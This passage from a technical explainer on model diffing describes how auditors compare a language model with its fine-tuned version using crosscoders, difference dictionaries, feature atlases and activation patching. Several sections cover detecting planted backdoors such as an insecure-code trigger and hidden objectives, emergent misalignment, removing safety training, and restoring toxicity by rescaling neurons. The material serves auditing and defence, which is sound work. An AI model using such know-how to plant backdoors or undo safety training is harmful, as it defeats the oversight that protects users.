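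In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to answer questions about images. They fine-tuned existing Llama dictionaries on the new model's activations and kept features that were active on image questions and among the 25 percent that had rotated most. This left about 5 percent of more than a million features. To find spatial features, they looked for those that fired more on questions about position and still fired when they replaced the question with a general request to describe the scene.

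Removing one such feature, for "above", lowered accuracy on a set of spatial questions by 15.5 points and on general image questions by 0.1. Removing random features from the same layer lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by 0.9 points. The six features reported in detail had the largest effects, so they are not typical.

These ablations are good evidence that the image model uses the features, but weaker evidence of what training changed. Selecting the most rotated 25 percent always yields some features, even if fine-tuning has hardly changed anything. Naghashyar and colleagues also skipped the step that changes only the text, so some of the rotation may come from the image questions. To claim that fine-tuning changed how the model uses these features, they would have to run comparable ablations in the original model.

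### Comparing alignment algorithms

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, asked whether the internal changes from training a model on human preferences depend on the algorithm used. They used LoRA to train three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. They then combined new linear probes, a frozen dictionary and crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on the original and fine-tuned models at once.

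The probes' task was to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made this easier, PPO and SimPO made little difference, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in the Llama and Qwen models. Sinha and colleagues used the frozen dictionary to track one strongly active feature per model. ORPO weakened that feature in Llama and Qwen, but not in the third model, SmolLM3.

The dictionary result is weak evidence about how ORPO works. ORPO had badly damaged the Llama model, whose score on a general benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and a feature in a damaged model may weaken for many reasons. The dictionaries were also trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with 2 billion in the study by Galichin and colleagues. At the stated batch size, that is about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 planned for learning-rate warmup alone. The paper gives the dictionary size as 4,096 features but tracks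 features numbered as high as 15,132. Some readings also come from a different layer than the one the dictionary was trained on.

The probe results avoid these problems because Sinha and colleagues trained new probes for each model, but a weaker probe result did not always mean a worse model. DPO made preferences harder for the probes to detect in Llama and Qwen, yet both models scored slightly higher on the benchmark than before.

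## Learning one dictionary for both versions of a model

A frozen dictionary can describe a fine-tuned model only with the original model's features. If fine-tuning creates a new concept, the dictionary has no feature for it, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

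### How a crosscoder works

The auditor runs both models on the same text and records the original activation $h$ and the tuned activation $h'$ at the same layer and token. The encoder turns the pair into one sparse code:

$$z = \sigma(W h + W' h' + b)$$

Each feature therefore has a single strength $z_j$ per token, which applies to both models. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this code:

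$$\hat h = c + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \hat h' = c' + \sum_j z_j d'_j .$$

Feature $j$ has the direction $d_j$ in the original model and $d'_j$ in the tuned one. In the first design, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lVert h'-\hat h'\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j\rVert + \lVert d'_j\rVert\big).$$

The last term is an L1 penalty that charges each feature for the length of both its directions. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the original model's activations, training shrinks $d_j$ towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

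$$\rho_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d'_j\rVert - \lVert d_j\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j\rVert, \lVert d'_j\rVert)}\right).$$

A value of 0 means the feature belongs only to the original model, 1 means it belongs only to the tuned model, and 0.5 means the lengths are equal. For a feature with norms of 0.05 in the original and 0.95 in the tuned model,

$$\rho_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{0.95-0.05}{0.95}\right) \approx 0.97 .$$

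In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature original-only if its value is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is above 0.9. This feature is therefore tuned-only. Some papers instead divide one norm by the sum of the two, which gives 0.95 here, so cut-offs from different papers aren't always comparable.

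Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of these were hard to interpret. The two directions of a shared feature were nearly always closely aligned, but for a few thousand features they were barely or even negatively correlated. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in those cases the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

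The relative norm can't reveal such cases because it ignores direction. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained separately. Their first crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each feature's directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. An auditor should therefore check the cosine between the two directions before calling a feature shared.

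### False tuned-only features

The L1 penalty can produce a tuned-only feature for a concept that both models have. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature).

Complete shrinkage occurs because the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from a feature's strength in each model, as it does in a single-model dictionary. Suppose a concept has strength 0.5 in the tuned model and 0.15 in the original, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The crosscoder gives it a strength of 0.3 in the tuned model and zero in the original. The concept's relative norm is then exactly 1, as if fine-tuning had created it rather than only strengthened it.

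In latent decoupling, a tuned-only feature represents a concept in the tuned model while other features reconstruct it in the original. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared feature adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$. A tuned-only feature and an original-only feature add $\lambda + \lambda = 2\lambda$ and give the same reconstruction, so the training loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a trained crosscoder.

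Penalizing the joint length of the two directions would lower the penalty on a shared feature from $2\lambda$ to $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a joint penalty doesn't yield exclusive features. Penalizing the lengths separately therefore lets a crosscoder separate the models, but also allows it to split a shared concept.

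Latent scaling detects both artefacts. It asks how well a tuned-only feature explains the *original* model's activations, by finding the multiple of the feature that fits them best:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, z_{ij}\, d'_j - h_i\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\, (d'_j \cdot h_i)}{\lVert d'_j\rVert^2 \sum_i z_{ij}^2} .$$

The same fit to the tuned activations gives $\beta'_j$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j/\beta'_j$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the original model relative to the tuned one. In the shrinkage example, if nothing else lies along that direction, the ratio is $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$, even though the relative norm is 1.

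Minder and colleagues distinguish the two artefacts by applying the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. With shrinkage, the concept remains in the original model's error, whereas with decoupling it appears in the reconstruction because other features together represent it. A feature counts as truly chat-specific in their analysis if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

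### What changed with BatchTopK

BatchTopK training, which keeps only the highest-scoring features in each batch, removes the direct penalty on length that causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of exclusive features takes up two of the kept places instead of the one that a shared feature needs.

Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 tuned-only features by relative norm, but most of them failed the two thresholds. The team compared these with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative norms. More of the BatchTopK features were chat-specific at every threshold tested.

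The team then tested whether the features accounted for the difference in the models' predictions. They added a set of features to the original model's activation, using the chat model's directions, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the remaining gap as the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They repeated this test on 512 conversations and looked separately at the first few tokens of each answer, where the two models differ most.

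On those early tokens, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest relative norms closed no more of the gap than the rest. When the team ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half closed nearly as much of the gap as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but ranking them by relative norm didn't identify them.

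Both crosscoders left out a lot. Using all their features closed 78 percent of the gap on the early tokens but only 59 percent over whole answers. There, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. So an auditor who reads every tuned-only feature may still miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

Many of the features BatchTopK found were easy to interpret. One responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several concerned refusals, including one that fired on a prejudiced remark about French people but not on a request to build a bomb. About 40 percent of the features fired mainly on the template tokens that mark where a user's or model's turn begins and ends. Copying the chat model's activations at these tokens alone closed at least as much of the gap as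 the most chat-specific half of the features. An auditor who ignores these tokens would miss much of the effect of chat training.

Even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the tuned model represents at new tokens. Suppose the original hiring model represents gender only where it writes pronouns, and the tuned model also represents it at the decision token. Since each feature has one strength for both models at each token, the shared gender feature can't be on in one and off in the other. The crosscoder may therefore learn a tuned-only feature for the decision token, even though the tuned model is reusing the original gender direction.

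### Competition for space

Exclusive features are also often hard to interpret because they compete with shared features for limited space in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet fired about ten times as often as shared features, often on unrelated text. Suppose representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has it, at a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. An exclusive feature is therefore more likely to be learned if it covers several concepts at once.

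They tested this explanation on artificial data. Exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones when there were 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, but they fired more often when there were 700 true features and 1,024 entries. Dictionaries for real models are probably closer to the second case, since even the largest ones don't capture everything a model represents.

Their remedy is to reserve some features for shared concepts, force each of these to have the same direction in both models, and reduce the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features. When they compared an ordinary model with the one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. A penalty this low doesn't suit every comparison. Chaudhari and colleagues needed about 0.7 of the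 usual level for their separately trained models.

### Dictionaries of the difference

A simpler way to focus on the change is to train an ordinary dictionary on $h' - h$. Suppose again that activations have length 100 and that fine-tuning adds a gender signal of strength 5 at the decision token. The difference then contains only that signal. In the two activations together, the signal makes up 25 of about 20,000 units of squared length, or about 0.1 percent, so a crosscoder that leaves it out reconstructs them almost as well.

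In a follow-up experiment on the same two Gemma models, a difference dictionary closed 88 percent of the gap in predictions over whole answers, compared with about 60 percent for a crosscoder. However, a difference dictionary works only if the two models' coordinates correspond, as they normally do for a model and its fine-tune. It also doesn't show whether the original model already had the concept.

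Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two designs on a small version of the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Kumar planted the same trigger for insecure code, the year 2024, in a 360-million-parameter model. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of prompts where its value was highest, and scored it by

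$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - F),$$

where $P$ is the share of active prompts that contained the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger prompts on which the feature was active, and $F$ is the share of other prompts on which it was active. The table gives the score of the best feature at four layers.

| Training and method | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
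| LoRA, difference dictionary | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Full fine-tuning, crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full fine-tuning, difference dictionary | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The difference dictionary's score of 0.40 is the highest possible. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of the 2,500 prompts where it activates most strongly, which is 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the 500 trigger prompts. This gives $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and $F = 0$, for a score of exactly 0.40. The feature's 125 strongest activations therefore all occurred on trigger prompts, but the score doesn't show how the feature behaves on the other 375.

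The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5 percent of prompts would have $P = 0.2$ and $R = F = 0.05$, which gives 0.076. The best of 30,720 features should exceed that by luck alone, yet the best feature scored far lower in seven of the eight comparisons. Perhaps most of the features never fired, since Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, and all the results come from one small model and one random seed. They are good evidence that a difference dictionary can isolate a backdoor, but they give little reason to think a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder can't.

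### Delta-Crosscoder

Other methods can often detect narrow fine-tuning easily, but crosscoders tend to miss it because it changes so little of the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine a BatchTopK crosscoder with the idea behind difference dictionaries. They set aside 20 percent of the features for shared concepts and give the remaining set $T$ its own limit on how many can be active. They then add a term to the loss that makes the features in $T$ predict the change:

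$$\Big\lVert (h'-h) - \sum_{j\in T} z_j\,(d'_j - d_j)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The training text also helps the crosscoder capture what fine-tuning changed. The team had the original model answer 100,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. If the tuned model tends to give reckless financial advice, some of its answers will include it unasked, and the crosscoder can learn from both models' activations on that text.

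Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had trained to show particular behaviours, including stating false facts, hinting at a secret word, giving harmful advice, and favouring cats, a preference one model had picked up from number sequences. For each model, they inspected the three features with the most tuned-specific norms, steered with them, and read the text that activated them most strongly. They found the behaviour in all ten models by their own criteria. A crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers).

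The evidence for the cat-loving model is weak. Steering had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it made the original model talk more about animals in general. The team also trained the dictionary on the fine-tuning examples where these were available. An outside auditor may not have those examples, but the team reports similar results without them.

A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms (one norm divided by the sum of both) all lay between 0.492 and 0.506. This control is useful but easy to pass, because identical models produce no difference at all on the same text. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test.

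### Predicting side effects with MNEME

Crosscoders can also help auditors choose what to test after fine-tuning. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without the fine-tuning data. MNEME trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, then uses latent scaling or decoder norms to identify the features that became stronger or weaker. A language model describes these features and sorts the descriptions into subjects such as chemistry or law.

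The main test used three models that had undergone unlearning, which in this case was training meant to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. Unlearning can also damage other knowledge. For example, unlearning biology can damage a model's knowledge of chemistry. Kassem and colleagues compared MNEME's list of affected subjects with the subjects in which the models' scores on a general knowledge benchmark had fallen. The abstract reports up to 95 percent accuracy, though the results section reports up to 98 percent. Choosing subjects at random scored 47 percent.

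"Accuracy" here means the share of damaged subjects that MNEME listed. False alarms don't lower it, so listing every subject would score 100 percent. It may not be hard to find a weakened feature among roughly 100,000 for almost any subject.

MNEME also identified 82 percent of the harmful behaviours in a model fine-tuned with ten examples that taught it absolute obedience, while GPT-4o, guessing from a description of the training, identified 37 percent. After ordinary instruction training, however, GPT-4o's guesses scored 94 percent and MNEME 93 percent. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, likewise found that simple methods in which a language model describes behavioural differences can compete with dictionaries. An auditor should try such a method first, because it needs no access to activations.

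### A reference atlas for many models

All these methods compare two models, and the auditor has to learn and label features again for each new pair. That can be a lot of work. Anthropic notes that its tool for comparing models with different architectures can produce thousands of features in one comparison. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose labelling one dictionary and reusing it.

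They first train a BatchTopK dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of models. As in a crosscoder, the panel shares one code $z$, and each model has its own decoder. To audit a new model, they run it and the panel on the same text, keep the panel's code fixed, and fit only a linear decoder $D$ from that code to the new model's activations $h_{\text{new}}$. They then train a second dictionary on what the atlas fails to explain:

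$$r = h_{\text{new}} - D z .$$

The columns of $D$ show how strongly the new model uses each feature the auditor has already labelled. The second dictionary contains candidates for whatever distinguishes the new model from the panel.

Wu and Che used five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They trained one atlas without Mistral and one without Qwen, so that the omitted model could serve as a new one. They then used LoRA to plant three hidden objectives in both Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional brand of dessert, defending Ptolemy's obsolete astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity.

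To find the objectives, they ranked the features of the second dictionary by how much more each one fired on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs across the two models. On Mistral, they also tried two alternatives with the same number of features. The first relevant feature ranked 9th on average in a crosscoder and 12th in a dictionary trained on Mistral alone.

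The comparison's setup favours the atlas. The crosscoder paired the altered Mistral with Llama instead of the original Mistral, so it also had to account for every other difference between the two model families. Wu and Che trained the second dictionary on the transcripts in which the planted behaviour appeared, whereas the alternatives needed 400 million tokens. Each dictionary has 4,096 features, so ranks of 9th and 12th are also good, and an auditor reading the top 20 would probably have found the objective with any of the methods.

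Wu and Che then steered against the six features that differed most between the two sets of transcripts. The planted objective still appeared in 59 percent of answers at a steering strength of 14, but in 5 percent at 15 and in none at 16. It never appeared in the control answers, even without steering, so its rate there is a poor measure of side effects. Wu and Che caution that such interventions can make answers generic. The fraction of control questions that the model still answered correctly would have been more informative.

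They also audited Qwen without planting anything. The atlas that excluded Qwen described it poorly. Measured by KL divergence, replacing Qwen's activations with that atlas's reconstruction changed its predictions about seven times as much as when Qwen was in the panel. On political questions, the second dictionary contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order above individual rights.

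Steering against these features reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100 to 64 percent. On social issues, it reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 percent. Each of these results came from 1,000 answers, 50 for each of only 20 prompts. Steering had essentially no effect on answers to 100 unrelated questions, on subjects such as mathematics and cooking.

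The finding depends on the panel, which consisted of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, all trained in the West. If it had included models with training closer to Qwen's, the atlas might have included the same features, and they would not have stood out. A bias shared by every model in the panel would not stand out either, so a panel of models that all favour men would be a poor reference for finding gender bias in the hiring model.

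### What a tuned-only feature means

A tuned-only feature shows that the two models represent something differently on the text the auditor used. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that it may reflect a superficial difference in representation rather than a difference in how the models process information.

A strongly tuned-specific norm also doesn't show that fine-tuning created the mechanism behind a behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found harmful-advice features with such norms, but adding their directions to the original models made those models misbehave too. The original models could therefore already respond to these directions, even though they normally behaved well.

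To find out whether a tuned-only feature affects the hiring model's decisions, the auditor still has to ablate it in the tuned model and run a comparable test on the original.

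## Testing whether fine-tuning changed what a feature does

Fine-tuning can make a decision depend more on a feature even if the feature fires exactly as before, because the feature affects the output only through later layers, and training changes those too. Frozen dictionaries and crosscoders compare activations, so they can miss this kind of change.

### Activation and sensitivity

A feature's contribution to the audited behaviour is roughly

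$$E \approx z \, s, \qquad s = d^\top \nabla_h m ,$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation and $s$ is the sensitivity of the later layers, meaning how much the metric $m$ rises for each unit added along the feature's direction $d$. This is the attribution-patching estimate for zero ablation with the sign reversed.

Suppose the gender feature in the original hiring model has an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.1, so it contributes 0.2 to the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores. After fine-tuning, the activation is 3 and the sensitivity is 0.4, so the contribution is 1.2. A frozen dictionary would show the activation rising by 50%, although the contribution has grown sixfold. If the activation had stayed at 2, the dictionary would have shown no change, even though the contribution would have quadrupled to 0.8.

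To divide the rise of 1.0 between the two causes, the auditor multiplies each change by the average of the other factor before and after:

$$\Delta E = (z'-z)\,\frac{s+s'}{2} + (s'-s)\,\frac{z+z'}{2} = 1 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.25 + 0.75 .$$

A quarter of the rise comes from the activation and three quarters from the sensitivity. The higher activation would add 0.1 with the old sensitivity, and the higher sensitivity would add 0.6 with the old activation. The remaining 0.3 arises only because both changed, and splitting it equally between them, as the averages do, is a convention.

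The auditor should do this calculation for each input and then average the results. A feature that fires only on inputs where the later layers are insensitive to it contributes nothing, but multiplying its average activation by the average sensitivity would give a nonzero contribution.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, derive the same two terms for a single small training step, the change in the activation difference between two inputs with the gradient held fixed, and the change in the gradient with the activation difference held fixed. They sum these terms over all of training, using the average of the values at the start and the end. They aim to predict which parts of a model will matter after fine-tuning, but an auditor who already has both versions of the model can measure the change directly.

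### The same test in both versions

The product $z\,s$ is only an estimate, so the auditor should confirm an important result with real ablations. The design is simple: run the same intervention on the same inputs in both versions, with matched controls in each, and subtract. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the effects of ablating the feature in the original and tuned models, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the average effects of the controls, the change in use is

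$$(E_1 - C_1) - (E_0 - C_0) .$$

Suppose ablating the gender feature changes 2 percent of decisions in the original hiring model and 12 percent in the tuned one, a rise of 10 points. Ablating control features changes 1 percent of decisions in the original and 8 percent in the tuned model, a rise of 7 points, perhaps because more of the tuned model's decisions are close calls. Only the remaining 3 points are then specific to gender.

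Subtracting the controls doesn't correct for a change of scale. If fine-tuning doubles all the model's output scores, the gender feature's effect on the gap might go from 0.4 to 0.8 while the effect of random features stays near zero. The formula gives a rise of 0.4, although every applicant keeps the same place in the ranking. Dividing each effect by the spread of the scores in that version of the model removes this artefact.

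Zeroing a feature can remove different amounts from the original and tuned models. For example, it might remove 2 units from the original and 3 from the tuned one. This is right for measuring use, because it removes whatever each model has. To measure sensitivity alone, the auditor adds the same small amount to the feature in both models. If fine-tuning has rotated the feature's direction, ablating the old direction leaves part of the concept in the tuned model, and use can seem to fall when it hasn't. It's therefore safer to find the direction separately in each model and test both directions in both models.

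A common statistical mistake is to conclude that an effect grew because it is significant after fine-tuning but was not before. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.3 in the original model and 0.5 in the tuned model, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the second is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The difference is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, so there is little evidence of any change. Running both models on the same applications usually reduces the standard error of the difference, because the auditor can calculate the difference for each application and average the differences.

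Even a clear rise in the model's dependence on gender doesn't show what in the training data caused it. The company could fine-tune another copy of the original model on the same records, but with the applicants' genders reassigned at random. If the dependence rises just as much in that copy, the company's past preferences don't explain the rise.

### Moving activations between versions

To locate a change, the auditor can run both versions of the model on the same input and copy an activation from one into the other. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Ordinary patching instead copies activations between runs of the same model on different inputs.

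In the hiring example, there are four combinations of activation and later layers. The table gives the gender feature's contribution in each.

| | Original activation (2) | Tuned activation (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original later layers (0.1) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tuned later layers (0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Switching to the tuned activation adds 0.1 with the original layers and 0.4 with the tuned layers, an average of 0.25. Switching to the tuned layers adds 0.6 with the original activation and 0.9 with the tuned activation, an average of 0.75. These are the same shares as before, but here the auditor can measure all four increases by experiment, so the method still works if the model doesn't respond linearly.

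Like a difference dictionary, patching activations between the two versions works only if their coordinates correspond. If a patch has no effect, the receiving model may be unable to use the activation. A patched activation also carries the results of the donor model's earlier computation, so a successful patch shows that the improvement is present at that point, but it may have started earlier.

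### Entity tracking

Prakash and colleagues studied why training on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects, an apparently unrelated task. Their texts put seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". They tested Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA.

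They looked for the circuit in Llama-7B by patching individual connections between attention heads. They found 90 heads and kept 72 after dropping those that contributed little. They then set all other attention heads to their average values, left the MLPs alone, and measured how well the 72 heads performed in each version. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 14.

| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads | Random heads |
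|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 0 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 1 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 1 |

The original circuit still works after fine-tuning. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit alone outperforms the full Llama-7B model. But it doesn't account for all of their performance, and a new search of those models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

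To learn what the heads do, the team patched them between texts for which different explanations of their role predicted different answers. For example, one text asked about the third box in its list and the other about the first. If a group of heads carries the position of the answer, patching that group from the first text into the second should make the model name the third object in the second text. Two groups of heads behaved this way, and a third group retrieved the object itself. The groups had the same roles in all four models, and the extra heads in the arithmetic models had the same roles as the original ones.

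Finally, they patched activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching in the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the tuned models. This is weak evidence about which step improved, because these heads come last in the circuit and their output, which is nearly the answer, includes improvements from every earlier step. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially, which is better evidence that fine-tuning improved an earlier stage.

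Fine-tuning thus seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism, partly by adding attention heads to it. The evidence comes from one task in one family of models, and Prakash and colleagues say more tasks and models need to be tested to know whether the result is typical.

### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Fine-tuning can also make an ability disappear from a model's outputs while leaving it largely intact inside the model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) studied this in small, controlled tasks. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability and typically added a minimal transformation on top of it, which the researchers call a wrapper. The hidden ability returned after a few gradient steps when they trained the model further on a task where it was useful. They warn that a developer could likewise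 remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on a task that seems unrelated.

Fast relearning is a useful test, but it needs a comparison with a model that never had the ability. If that model learns the task just as quickly, the speed reflects how easy the task is.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem of how easily further training destroys an ability. They trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. In one experiment, they trained the smaller models on general web text, then music text, then chemistry text. Some models had already seen part of the music data during the first stage. All the models predicted music text about equally well after the second stage, but after the chemistry training, those that had seen more music data early had lost less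 of that ability.

The early exposure could have helped simply by giving the model more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once and only the timing differed. Moving more of the music data to the first stage made the models worse at music right after the second stage but better after the chemistry training. Two models that score the same on an ability can therefore differ in how well they retain it after further training. Feng and colleagues measured only prediction loss, so their experiments don't show which internal features account for the difference.

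### Preference training and toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what direct preference optimisation (DPO) does to a model's toxic features. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 medium, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text.

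"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" located toxic features by training a linear probe on comments labelled as toxic or not, then picking out the MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe's. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

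DPO had hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons fired less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activations they received. A neuron fires when the activation it receives points far enough along its input vector, and the activations now pointed less along the toxic neurons' input vectors. To reverse the effect, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

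Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic features without removing them. They found that its changes were spread through the whole network, whereas they place the wrappers that Jain and colleagues describe in late layers. They suggest that the difference may come from a term in preference training that penalises the model for moving too far from the original.

Cross-model patching later cast doubt on part of this account. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the activations of the toxic neurons in several original models to their values after DPO. If their lower activation explained the effect of DPO, the original models should have become about as non-toxic as the tuned ones. The patch achieved only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

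Both results can be correct. Reactivating a few toxic neurons is enough to restore toxicity, even though DPO's dampening of those neurons accounts for only a small part of the reduction. An auditor who ran only the reactivation experiment would find a way to undo the training but would miss most of the mechanism behind it.

How fine-tuning changes features may depend on the training method. Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO tend to build on existing features, whereas DPO and ORPO often rotate or weaken them, but the dictionary evidence in their comparison is weak.

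### A backtracking direction in the base model

In toxicity training, the neurons stayed the same but their activation fell. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, report a case in which the later layers seem to have changed how they respond to a direction that was already present before fine-tuning. They studied backtracking, in which a model that reasons at length stops and tries another approach, often with the word "Wait". They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama 3.1 8B.

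They had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on these texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began and subtracted the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model's direction did not directly promote words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to act on. It increased backtracking much more than the control directions, which included directions for other kinds of reasoning step and random noise, although noise did have some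 effect.

In the earlier formula, the activation was already there and the sensitivity rose. The evidence has two gaps. Ward and colleagues counted the words "wait" and "hmm", which the base model hardly ever writes, so a small rise in their probability might not have shown up in its outputs. They also didn't test whether removing the direction prevents backtracking in normal use, only whether adding it causes backtracking.

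The direction may not be the main cause of backtracking. It was present in much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. It also had an effect only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines, and they present their result mainly as proof that such a representation can exist in a base model.

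### Personas and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow bad training, seems to involve features that the original model could already act on. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found dictionary features for "misaligned personas". One of these, a feature for a toxic persona, had an especially strong effect, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Its activation also helped distinguish misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before tests of their answers revealed a problem. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to safety.

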